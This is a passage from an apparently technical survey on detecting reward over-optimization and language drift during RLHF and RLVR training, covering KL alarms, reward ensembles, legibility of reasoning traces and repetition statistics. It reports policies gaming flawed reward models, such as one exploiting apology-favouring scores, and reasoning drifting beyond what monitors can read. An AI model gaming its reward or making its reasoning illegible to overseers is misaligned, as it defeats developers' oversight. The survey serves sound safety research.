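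Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning formula from 2022 also fits these win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. However, a quadratic curve in d, which has the same form as the best-of-n formula, fit about as well as the 2022 formula. The choice between these two matters for an alarm because they imply very different sensitivity to small errors in β.

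Divergence was still more useful than the other numbers available during training. The win rate had little relation to the training loss or to the model's accuracy at predicting which response people preferred, so a developer watching only the loss and accuracy would have had little indication that quality was falling.

Model size had a much larger effect here than in the 2022 experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further under the same settings and showed signs of over-optimization almost immediately, while the largest model was less prone to it. The effect was probably larger because a direct alignment model also serves as its own reward model, so changing its size changes both the policy and the proxy. Gao and colleagues varied these separately.

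*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studied a form of RLHF that encourages high entropy and does not use a reference model in its objective. At similar KL values, a 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely over-optimized, while models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters did not immediately collapse. Because the problem appeared at the middle size, a developer could not have adjusted a KL limit with a simple rule based on model size.

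### Ensembles of reward models

If the peak depends on the reward model's errors, a better reward should move it. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They tried combining the scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. To imitate disagreement between human raters, they also repeated the experiments with 25% of the preference labels reversed.

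With best-of-n sampling, using the lowest score in the ensemble and penalizing disagreement between its reward models both prevented any visible over-optimization up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. Averaging the scores failed to prevent it when the labels were noisy, because one badly mistaken model can still raise the average. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

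Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The two cautious methods reduced over-optimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality. How far a policy can drift before its quality falls therefore depends on how the developer combines the reward scores, even with the same policy and preference data.

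Disagreement among the ensemble's five models also provides a signal that divergence does not, because it reflects uncertainty about the reward itself. When Coste and colleagues trained against the plain average of the models' scores, the variance between those scores rose by a factor of two to three. Disagreement would miss any error that all five models share, which is a concern because they learned from the same data.

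Coste and colleagues' divergence readings are not comparable with the 2022 ones. For reinforcement learning, they used the k2 estimate, which becomes inaccurate at large divergences. A developer who copied a divergence limit from one paper to the other would be using a number measured on a different scale.

### Repeated rounds of feedback

Another way to improve the reward model is to retrain it on the policy's current responses. Bai and colleagues did this in 2022 by collecting new human comparisons of the latest policies' responses, training a new reward model on the old and new data, and training a new policy. In a controlled test with datasets of equal size, people preferred the policy trained on the mixture that included newer responses.

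Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how the curve changes over repeated rounds of RLHF. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, mostly with eight random seeds. In the first round, the gold score dropped sharply beyond about 200 nats and became negative, which means the policy was worse than when it started. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergence, so an alarm set at 200 nats after the first round would have been badly out of date.

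The best results came from training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarting the policy from the reference model every time. Improvements faded after about three rounds, and a little over-optimization remained after four.

Gao and colleagues had offered a formula for this situation. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. For k rounds of equal length, the gold score is then

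R = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

Setting the slope to zero shows that the peak is at k times the single-round value of d, and so at k² times the KL. In the illustrative run with β = 0.30, four rounds would raise the KL at the peak from 106 nats to about 1,700.

The later experiments are a reason not to rely on that figure. When Wolf and colleagues continued each round from the previous policy, so that the distance could accumulate, the policy over-optimized in the second round and did not recover, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Retraining the reward model lets a policy move further from the reference model before its quality peaks, but it may not restore the quality of a policy that is already past its peak.

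### How the data limit the useful divergence

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. It treats optimization as choosing among responses whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of m such responses is about σ × √(2 log m) above average when m is large.

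A policy that diverges by K nats can roughly choose the best of e^K responses, so its gain is at most σ × √(2K). The preference data impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no information about any others. If only a fraction p of responses are relevant to a given prompt, the gain cannot exceed σ × √(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The lower of the two limits applies, so once K is well above log(pM), further divergence can't raise true quality.

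The useful range of divergence grows slowly with more data because it depends on log M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, so if p is close to 1, 500 times as much data only about doubles the range.

Aouad and colleagues tested the idea with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score and log M explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies.

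The experiment supports the predicted height of the peak better than its location, because the fits relate the amount of data to the best gold score, not to the divergence at which that score occurred. The theory predicts that gains level off, but not how steeply quality then falls. The tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, and the earlier results give no reason to expect reinforcement learning to peak at the same number of nats. The formula is a good argument for revising a divergence limit whenever the preference data change, but it does not specify what the limit should be.

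### What it takes to locate the peak

KL divergence alone measures only how far training has moved the policy from the reference model. It can locate the peak in true quality only after gold labels, from human judges or a stronger reward model, have shown where quality declined in a comparable run. That run can use a policy of a different size if the 2022 result holds, but it should use the same reward model, reward model data and training method.

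A developer can try to avoid the bad run by fitting the curve early and predicting the peak, but small measurement errors change the prediction substantially. In the reinforcement learning formula, R/d is linear in log d, so two gold measurements are enough to estimate α and β. Suppose α is again 1 and β is 0.30, and the developer measures the gold score at 9 and 36 nats. If both measurements are exact, the predicted peak is 106 nats. If the second is 5% too low, the predicted peak is 68 nats, and if it is 5% too high, 186. More checkpoints would narrow this range, but each needs its own gold labels, and a developer who has those labels can also watch for the decline directly.

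The split-data test by Bai and colleagues is a cheaper substitute for human evaluation. A second reward model, trained on a separate set of comparisons, can score every checkpoint automatically. Unlike rising divergence, a widening gap between the two models' scores is direct evidence that the policy is exploiting one of them.

Gold scores also contain errors. The gold model in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) agreed with human preferences 75.2% of the time on validation data, just above the 60% to 75% that Coste and colleagues give as typical agreement between human raters. A policy could still exploit a weakness that the gold model shares with its proxy. Gao and colleagues also expected their formulas to break down for policies that could deliberately manipulate the reward model, though they thought their GPT-3 policies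 were too weak to do this.

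## Language drift when models are trained for a task

Language drift is the loss of ordinary grammar, word meaning or legibility during training for task success. It can happen because the reward depends on the outcome rather than on the words that led to it. The experiments with gold scores treated quality as a single number, which may not cover this loss.

Researchers first studied language drift in pairs of small models that had to cooperate through English messages. More recently, they have looked for it in the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In several of these experiments, the text stayed fluent while its meaning changed, which may be harder for a drift signal to detect than strange text. In others, the text became strange while the model got better at its task.

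### A translation game

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) describes a game in which drift is easy to measure. One model translates a French sentence into English, and a second model translates that English into German. The sentences are captions of photographs, and every caption exists in all three languages. Both models had already been trained to translate using transcripts of TED talks, so the messages between them started out as English.

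Training rewarded only the German translation. The first model's reward was the log-probability that the second model gave to the correct German caption after reading the English message, while the second model learned to predict that caption. Training did not use the human English captions, so Lee and colleagues could check the messages against them. They scored both languages with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. They also measured how unlikely the English was under a separate language model.

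At first the messages became extremely long, because nothing in training pushed the first model to stop and it kept repeating the same token. Lee and colleagues therefore capped each message at the length of the French sentence. They then tried adding two terms to the reward. A fluency term raised the reward for messages to which a language model assigned high probability. A grounding term raised it for messages that an image-retrieval model could match to the right photograph.

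| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second model only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models, task reward alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Task reward and grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Task reward and fluency | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Task reward, fluency and grounding | 23.65 | 27.87 |

The fluency rows use a language model trained on Wikipedia. With the task reward alone, the German improved by 8 points and the English worsened by 15. Training only the second model improved the German by 6 points and left the English unchanged, so most of the improvement did not require drift. The two extra terms also improved the German, so in this game constraining the language helped with the task.

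### Fluent messages with changed meanings

The fluency term preserved grammar much better than meaning. Messages from the run that used only this term were slightly less surprising to the language model than messages from the run with both terms, but they matched the human captions less well. A developer who monitored only surprise would have wrongly judged the fluency-only run to be the better one.

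Lee and colleagues also counted how often the first model produced the exact word that a human translator had used. Adding the fluency term raised this rate from 57% to 72% for determiners, such as "the", hardly changed it for nouns (38% to 39%), and lowered it from 32% to 21% for adjectives. Adding grounding brought the rate for adjectives back up to 33%. In one example, the photograph shows an old man in a black jacket. The model with the fluency term wrote "a old man in a jacket", and the German translation left out the color too.

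Some of the damage came from the choice of language model. A model trained on image captions instead of Wikipedia raised the English score to 25.05 without any grounding. The choice also matters to a developer who measures perplexity, because the same text can have high or low perplexity depending on what the scoring model was trained on.

Some words took on new meanings. One model trained on the task reward alone wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the English version has "child", although nothing in the training data connects the two words. The second model had learned to translate "punk" as the German word for child. These swaps were less common with the fluency term, and Lee and colleagues saw none when they used both terms.

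Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguished three kinds of drift and proposed a way to measure each:

- Structural drift is a loss of fluency or grammar. A low probability under a general language model indicates it.
- Semantic drift means that a message no longer fits what it describes. A low probability under a captioning model that can see the image indicates it.
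- Pragmatic drift means that a person and the model's training partner understand the same message differently. A gap between their success rates at the task indicates it.

In their game, a speaker and a listener both see two cartoon scenes. The speaker describes one, and the listener has to pick it out. The speaker started as a captioning model, and the two models then trained together. When the scenes were similar, people picked the right one from the original captions 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the models trained on task success alone, the listener was right 82% of the time but people were right only 62% of the time, and one of the speaker's messages consisted mostly of the word "camping".

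A KL penalty prevented nearly all of the structural drift, and the messages stayed almost as fluent as the original captions. Their average log-probability fell from −8.6 to −11.8, compared with −442 without the penalty. But people still chose correctly only 69% of the time, and the penalty prevented less than half of the loss in human understanding.

In another test by Lazaridou and colleagues, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target scene. When the speaker learned only how to choose, people identified the target slightly more often than the trained listener did, at 92% against 88%. When both models could also change how they processed the images, the listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one round the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, and the listener still picked the right one. The pair had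 apparently learned to use the sentence to signal some other detail, perhaps the color of the hat.

Every message in that test was fluent, accurate and written by a person, so perplexity under an ordinary language model would not have revealed a problem. KL divergence would have increased only slightly as the speaker's choices changed. If a reference model picks each of five captions equally often, the reverse KL of any new way of choosing among them is at most log 5, or about 1.6 nats.

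Meaning can also drift in the model that follows the instructions. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, studied a strategy game in which one model selects from 500 common English instructions and another carries them out. Training the two together raised their win rate from 30.3% to 65.7%, but the second model started building units other than the ones named in its instructions. The meaning of "swordman" shifted the most. Jacob and colleagues suggest this happened because spearmen are slightly stronger, so a model that builds spearmen instead wins more often.

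The second model won only 48.4% of its games when paired with an instructor that still used words as people had. Part of that drop may reflect a weaker instructor. Still, comparing messages with those of a reference model could not detect a change in how the reader interprets them. Drift was lower when the second model had to work with several instructors, each playing under different rules.

### Seeded iterated learning

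Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, tried to prevent drift without an external model of English or any images. Their method repeats a cycle, which in the translation game works like this:

1. Copy the current pair of models, and train the copies on the task for 4,000 steps.
2. Have the copied French-to-English model, called the teacher, translate a set of sentences.
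3. Train the original French-to-English model, called the student, to imitate those translations for only 200 steps.
4. Let the English-to-German model adapt to the student for 300 steps, then start again.

The imitation phase is meant to be short enough that the student picks up the teacher's regular patterns but misses its odd ones. The measurements fit this explanation, because after most imitation phases a language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's.

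With ordinary task training, the German score rose from 15.7 to 27.1 and the English score fell from 29.4 to 14.5. With seeded iterated learning, the German score reached 28.3 and the English score stayed at 29.4. Lu and colleagues also stopped seeded iterated learning after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary training. Each time, the English score soon fell sharply while the German score kept improving. So even a long period without drift doesn't guarantee that the rest of a run will be free of it.

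They also tested a KL penalty, which did worse than no constraint on both languages. They blame the part of the penalty that rewards varied output. This is weak evidence against the usual penalty, because they compared the policy with a language model trained on image captions rather than with a frozen copy of the policy.

The measures of drift gave conflicting results. Under seeded iterated learning, the messages became more probable under a language model than they had been before the game (surprisal fell from 2.49 to 2.15), but an image-retrieval test showed no improvement in their meaning. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, then measured the opposite direction, how probable human translations were under the trained model. On this measure, seeded iterated learning did worse than a method that continues to train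 on human examples during the task training. A model can thus write highly probable text while getting worse at predicting what people write, much as reverse and forward KL can give different results.

With the rehearsal method, the model's English instead held up for about 150,000 steps and then suddenly collapsed, and the collapse was reproducible. Lu and colleagues found that the task and the rehearsal began to push the weights in opposite directions at the same point as the collapse, so this conflict gave no early warning. Combining the two methods avoided the collapse.

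### Proofs about drift in RLVR

The models in these games were tiny by today's standards, and their task was communication itself. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, ask whether drift also affects reasoning traces, the steps a language model writes before its answer. Developers may want to monitor these traces for signs of bad intent, so the traces need to be legible, but RLVR that checks only the final answer doesn't directly reward legibility.

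They define the drift of a policy as

drift = average over prompts of KL(human ‖ policy)

Here "human" is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for a prompt. Nobody can compute it, so the proofs treat it as a fixed unknown. Unlike the usual monitoring measure, this definition compares the policy with human language instead of a frozen reference model, and it uses forward KL, so it becomes large when the policy stops writing what people write.

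The first theorem is that RLVR places no upper limit on this drift. To prove it, Sullivan and Koller construct a policy that always gives the best answer, but only after writing the reasoning that people are least likely to write. They mix this policy with the starting model and gradually increase the new policy's share. The average reward never falls, but all other reasoning becomes less probable. When the starting model's share reaches one thousandth, the drift has grown by about 6.9 nats, and every further tenfold cut adds 2.3 nats.

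The second theorem is that drift does have a finite limit under supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written examples. Drift is limited because the training keeps the model's average loss on the examples from rising, so the model must keep giving them reasonable probability, and the examples are a fixed distance from human language.

The limit in the proof may be far too high to matter in practice. It grows with the largest ratio between a response's probability among people and its probability in the training data. If one response is a million times more likely among people than in the data, the limit is at least about a million nats, and both kinds of training could stay far below that.

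The third theorem is that any finite limit on drift lowers the highest average reward a policy can reach. A perfect policy always gives the best answer, so it assigns zero probability to the other answers people sometimes write, which makes its drift infinite. Mixing a little of the perfect policy into the best policy within any finite limit raises the average reward, so the mixture's drift must exceed that limit.

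Sullivan and Koller take this to suggest that developers cannot keep reasoning traces easy to monitor without giving up performance on the hardest tasks. The theorem does not support that conclusion by itself because, as they acknowledge, it does not establish how much drift a given reward requires. Applying the definition to four imaginary policies shows that the amount can be small. The last three policies give correct answers with the same reasoning that people write when they are right, and any wrong answers with the reasoning that people write when they are wrong.

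| Imaginary policy | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|
| Writes gibberish half the time and human text otherwise | 0.69 |
| Wrong 0.001% of the time, where people are wrong 10% of the time | 0.83 |
| Right 99% of the time, where people are right 1% of the time | 4.50 |
| Never wrong | infinite |

The first policy drifts the least, although it is the only one a person could not read. The last policy's drift is infinite entirely because of the answers it never gives. Sullivan and Koller accept that drift can come from answers alone but still count it as language drift. They argue that if people usually get a problem wrong, a policy that writes typical human reasoning and then the right answer must be using the words in a new sense. That is true of such a policy, but a policy could instead learn to write like the few people who solve the problem.

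The proofs are idealized in other ways too. They treat any sequence of checkpoints with non-decreasing reward as a training run, even if no real algorithm would produce it. They also leave out the KL penalty and assume that people give every possible text at least some probability. In the translation game, a constraint on language raised the task score. This is consistent with the third theorem, which is about the best reward any policy could reach, and it shows that real training can be far enough from that best reward for a constraint to help.

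### A test with three small models

Since the theorems show only what is possible, Sullivan and Koller also propose a hypothesis about when drift happens. Some tasks require little more than making an existing behavior more frequent, which they call behavior sharpening. They expect little drift on such tasks and more on novel ones, where the model has to discover new behavior and may also discover new ways of using language.

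The test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with written solutions, and three base models: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each model was trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning on the written solutions. After the best settings were chosen for each pairing of model and training method, each pairing was run with five random seeds, for a total of 30 runs.

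To measure legibility, they cut each reasoning trace off at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length. Three other small models then received the partial trace without the question and predicted the trained model's answer. A correct prediction means the partial trace showed where the reasoning was going, even if the trained model's answer was wrong. In the table, a negative legibility gap means the traces from RLVR were harder to follow than those from supervised fine-tuning.

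| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct first answer before training | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Correct last answer before training | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility gap, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility gap, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

The first two rows show why Qwen is different. Before training, all three models answered the question and then kept inventing new ones, but the reward counted only the last answer. The two rows cover separate cases, so adding them shows that Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems. Roughly two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more of the task, and their traces, unlike Qwen's, became less legible than those of their supervised counterparts.

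The drift in Llama was mild enough that a reader could miss it. In one problem, Siobhan has 2 fewer jewels than Aaron, who has 25. The RLVR model wrote "2 - 25 = 23" and gave the correct answer, 23. In another, it called a $100 grooming fee the cost of the dog, then correctly gave $70 as the discounted price of the grooming. To check that the traces affected the answers, Sullivan and Koller replaced them with traces from other questions, which made the original answers less probable.

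Sullivan and Koller also had models from different seeds read one another's traces. For Llama and Gemma, the RLVR models were worse at following each other's traces than the supervised models were. They conclude that each run drifts in its own direction. If so, a list of odd phrases compiled from one run would be a poor way to detect drift in the next.

The results fit the hypothesis, but other explanations are possible. The comparison is with supervised fine-tuning, not with the models before training. Supervised fine-tuning imitates clear human solutions, so part of the gap may come from supervised traces becoming clearer rather than RLVR traces becoming less clear. The legibility score also depends on when the important step appears, so a clear trace scores badly if that step comes last. Only one of the three models mostly sharpened its behavior. It was also by far the most accurate, and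 correct arithmetic may be easier to follow.

The results are also limited to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and to one dataset. Sullivan and Koller have not yet run any experiments on the third theorem, so their work does not directly test the claimed trade-off between legibility and reward.

### Mixed languages and illegible reasoning

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) offers some evidence on that trade-off from a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went from pre-training to RLVR without first learning from examples of good answers. Over the run, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one trace. An alarm triggered by odd text could have stopped this run even though its gains were large and genuine.

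For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, consistency steadily worsened without the reward but remained stable with it. Mathematics scores stayed about the same, and coding scores fell slightly. The finished DeepSeek-R1, whose training also differed in other ways, scored 79.8% on the same competition.

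Sullivan and Koller cite the lower scores as consistent with their third theorem. But the fall was slight and limited to one kind of task, and many other things could explain it, such as a second reward competing with the first. Sullivan and Koller also doubt whether mixing languages counts as drift under their definition, since bilingual people do it too.

Switching languages can be harmful. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that as GRPO training continues, a model's reasoning reverts to the language that dominated its pre-training. Performance in languages with little training data then drops severely. The same change accompanied better results in one case and worse in the other, so a developer would need task scores in each language to tell the two cases apart.

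Some reasoning traces look like gibberish. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage of disconnected fragments that the evaluation organization METR found in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. They also cite a 2025 study by Jose reporting that several reasoning models produce illegible passages and perform worse without them.

Part of that study has not held up. Jose had used a copy of DeepSeek-R1 run by an outside hosting company. *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test on the same 100 science questions with a different host. The average illegibility score, judged by GPT-4o, fell from 4.31 to 2.28, the share of highly illegible traces from 20% to zero, and the share of wrong answers from 40% to 29%. Jose agreed that a bad hosting setup had probably contaminated the original results, but still thinks models may get some use out of illegible text.

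The faulty setup produced stranger text and worse answers, although the model was supposed to be the same. Gibberish in a training run may therefore come from a faulty rollout engine, like the one described earlier, rather than from drift in the policy.

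## Perplexity and repetition as warning signs

A drifting policy may write stranger text than the reference model does, which raises perplexity under the reference model. It may also write plainer text that repeats a few stock phrases, which can lower perplexity. Repetition statistics and entropy detect this repetition more directly, but neither measures the quality of the text.

### Perplexity under the reference model

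The surprise of a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives it. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 nats. Reference perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise of the policy's tokens under the reference model. A perplexity of 3.3 means that the average surprise is the same as for a choice among 3.3 equally likely tokens.

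Perplexity has a simple relationship to KL divergence. If P(y) is the policy's probability of a response y and Q(y) is the reference model's, then

−log Q(y) = −log P(y) + log( P(y) / Q(y) )

because the two log P(y) terms cancel. Averaging every term over the policy's own text gives

average surprise under the reference model = entropy of the policy + KL(policy ‖ reference)

The divergence here is the reverse KL. Dividing every term by the number of tokens gives the per-token version, and perplexity is the exponential of its left side.

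Suppose the policy's entropy is 1.2 nats per token before training. The policy is still identical to the reference model, so the KL is zero, the average surprise is 1.2 nats, and the perplexity is about 3.3. Training then lowers the entropy to 0.3 and raises the KL to 0.6, so the average surprise falls to 0.9 nats and the perplexity to about 2.5. The reference model now predicts the policy's text better than before, even though the policy has moved away from it. This happens whenever entropy falls by more than KL rises.

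In the earlier yes-or-no example, two policies are about equally far from the reference model, but one raises perplexity and the other lowers it. The first three columns of numbers are in nats per response, and each response has two tokens.

| Model writing the text | Entropy | Reverse KL | Average surprise | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.29 | 0 | 1.29 | 1.9 |
| Policy that usually writes "Yes!" | 0.84 | 1.12 | 1.96 | 2.7 |
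| Policy that always writes "Yes." | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.6 |

An alarm for high perplexity would catch only the policy that prefers "Yes!", so the alarm also needs a lower limit. To choose the limits, a developer can measure how much perplexity varies across several batches of the reference model's own responses. Even an alarm with both limits can miss drift, because the perplexity does not change if the entropy falls from 1.2 to 0.6 while the KL rises from 0 to 0.6.

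A developer who has the policy's probabilities can avoid the blind spot without extra computation, because Lambert's sample code already scores every sampled token under both models. Suppose the responses average 200 tokens, with a total log-probability of −60 under the policy and −180 under the reference model. Dividing by 200 gives an entropy of 0.3 nats per token, a surprise of 0.9 and a KL of 0.6. Perplexity adds nothing to the entropy and KL here. It is more useful when a developer has only the text, for example from an old log, because calculating it doesn't require the policy's probabilities.

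When a program combines responses, the order of the calculation changes the resulting perplexity. If two equally long responses have average surprises of 1 and 5 nats, their perplexities are 2.7 and 148, and the mean of those is 76. Averaging the surprise first and then taking the exponential gives 20. Only the second method fits the identity, and it is also less sensitive to a single odd response.

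When Lee and colleagues trained their translation models on the task reward alone, with no constraint on the language, the perplexity of the English messages soon rose distinctly. An upper limit on perplexity would have caught that run, but it would miss fluent messages that have lost their meaning.

### Why loops have low perplexity

Repetitive text is the main reason for the lower limit. Holtzman et al. (2019) and Welleck et al. (2019) pointed out that language models assign high probability to looping text. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which studies small models that transcribe documents, describes the mechanism as self-reinforcement, where a word becomes more likely to come next each time the model writes it. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) tests this directly by feeding a model the same sentence 100 times in a row and recording the average probability of the sentence's tokens at each repeat.

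A loop can have low perplexity even if the reference model almost never writes it. Suppose the reference model writes 200-token film reviews with an average surprise of 1.2 nats per token, or about 240 nats per review. Suppose also that it writes "amazing" 200 times in a row once in a billion responses, which is a total surprise of 20.7 nats, or about 0.10 per token. The loop is far more probable than any single ordinary review, but it hardly ever appears because there are so many possible ordinary reviews.

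If training turns the policy into one that writes only this loop, its entropy is zero, its KL is 20.7 nats per response, and the perplexity falls from 3.3 to 1.1. An alarm with only an upper limit on perplexity would not go off, and the fall would look like an improvement even though the policy is ruined. The total KL would reveal the change, but a developer might not notice it in the per-token KL, which is just 0.10 nats.

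Loops can also appear without reinforcement learning. In *On-the-Fly Attention Modulation for Neural Generation* (2021), a fine-tuned version of GPT-2 Large continued short stories by always choosing the most probable next token, and 35.4% of the consecutive sentences it wrote were exact repeats. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) also describes repetition as particularly severe when a program searches for the most probable text. It found a strong correlation between the amount of repetition in a model's training data and in its output across five datasets.

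These older results affect how a developer should measure repetition during training. A checkpoint may loop at a temperature of 0 even though it writes varied text at the training temperature. Because a high rate of repetition may reflect the data or the settings, the right baseline is the reference model's output on the same prompts, with the same sampling settings and length limit. A rise above that baseline is evidence that the policy has changed.

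### Four repetition statistics

Most repetition statistics count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. A bigram is a run of two. Suppose a policy writes these two responses to one prompt:

- the film is good and the film is fun
- the film is good and the cast is fun

Each response has nine words and therefore eight bigrams. In the first response, "the film" and "film is" each occur twice, so it has six distinct bigrams. The second has eight distinct bigrams, including all six from the first.

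| Statistic | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct share in the batch | distinct bigrams ÷ all bigrams | 8/16 = 0.50 |
| Repeated share within a response | 1 − distinct bigrams ÷ all bigrams | 0.25 and 0 |
| Similarity between responses | shared distinct bigrams ÷ distinct bigrams in either | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Compression ratio | original size ÷ compressed size | 72/37 = 1.9 |

The compression ratio comes from an imaginary compressor that replaces any long repeated string with a three-character pointer. The first response shrinks from 36 characters to 27, because the second "the film is" becomes a pointer. Most of the second response has already appeared in the first, so it shrinks from 36 characters to 10. Real compression software works similarly but adds a fixed overhead, so the ratio is meaningful only for long texts or large batches.

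Each statistic detects a different pattern. The repeated share within a response is best for detecting loops. It would miss a policy that gives the same loop-free answer to a prompt every time, but the similarity between responses to that prompt would reveal this. If the policy adds the same opening to answers on many different subjects, the distinct share falls and the compression ratio rises across the batch.

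The share of distinct n-grams falls as responses get longer or the batch gets bigger, even if the style stays the same, because common word pairs recur. Comparing samples with the same number of tokens removes most of this effect. Using longer n-grams also helps, because an ordinary response may use "of the" ten times but is unlikely to repeat the same eight-word sequence by chance.

How much repetition is normal also depends on the subject. Code repeats variable names, mathematical derivations copy most of the previous line, and good answers to a simple factual question all look alike. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that responses generally become more homogeneous late in training. Rising similarity is therefore weak evidence of harm on its own, and a developer should compare the similarity of responses on each task with that task's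 baseline instead of using one limit for all tasks.

Some training programs penalize repetition in the reward. *Long-MDR*, which trains research agents, subtracts 0.10 from the reward when an unsuccessful agent keeps repeating stock phrases. It subtracts the same amount for searches that repeat or closely resemble earlier ones, even if the final answer is right. These penalties may prevent wasteful loops, but they also make repetition statistics less reliable as warning signs, because the policy can learn to reword its searches just enough to avoid the penalty.

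### Why reward training can end in a single response

In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) warn that a model trained only to avoid toxic text can end up producing a single nonsensical but non-toxic sequence. A flawed sentiment classifier could have a similar effect. If it scores text by how positive the words are, it may score 200 repeats of "amazing" higher than any real review.

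The flaw in the classifier explains why the policy would choose that text, but not why it would write nothing else. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) trace this to the training objective. The average reward is highest when the policy always writes the response with the highest reward, and any probability on other responses, even good ones, lowers it. They call the result distribution collapse and say that it can appear in perplexity, entropy and the frequency of repetitions.

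Collapse can happen even with a perfect reward. If people preferred one review to all others, a policy that maximized their approval would write that review every time. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that for a task such as translation, a user may want only the best output. They argue, however, that a spread of outputs lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that the most probable output is often poor.

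The argument applies more strongly to reward models than to RLVR. A reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so one response usually scores highest. A checker that returns 1 for every correct answer gives them all the same top score, so any mixture of them satisfies the objective equally well. The objective therefore doesn't require repetition in such a run, which may instead come from the way the algorithm reinforces whatever it happens to sample.

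A KL penalty changes the best possible policy. Both papers show that the penalized objective is highest when

policy(y) = Q(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

where r(y) is the reward, β is the penalty coefficient and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Responses with high rewards become more common, but each one starts from its probability under the reference model.

How often the best policy exploits a modest flaw in the reward can depend heavily on β. Suppose half of the reference model's reviews are positive and earn a reward of 1, the negative half earn 0, and the loop earns 1.2. With β at 0.05, the best policy writes the loop about once in nine million responses. With β at 0.01, it writes the loop 49% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference model rises from 0.7 to 9.9 nats.

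Real training may never reach this best policy. A run that samples 150,000 responses would probably never produce a text that appears once in a billion. It could still get there gradually if reviews with two uses of "amazing" score slightly higher than reviews with one, and so on. The repeated share would then rise before the output became useless, so a repetition alarm could give early warning. If the policy finds a rewarding loop by luck, the change could be much more sudden.

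### A reward model that favored apologies

Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy found this pattern and kept exploiting it, and the training run collapsed. This is clearly reward hacking, because the apologies earned reward without making the answers better. Huang and colleagues don't report perplexity or repetition, so the case can't show which signal would have changed first.

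An apology is ordinary English, so adding one to each response may have little effect on perplexity. It also doesn't raise the share of repeated text within a response. But it should make responses more similar to each other and phrases such as "I apologize for" more frequent.

KL divergence could be surprisingly small. Suppose apologies appear in 2% of the reference model's responses and 60% of the policy's, and nothing else changes. The total divergence is

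0.6 × log(0.6 / 0.02) + 0.4 × log(0.4 / 0.98) = 1.7 nats

For responses of 300 tokens, that is less than 0.006 nats per token. Many healthy runs drift much further for good reasons, so the apologies would hardly stand out on a KL chart, even though a count of them would have risen thirtyfold.

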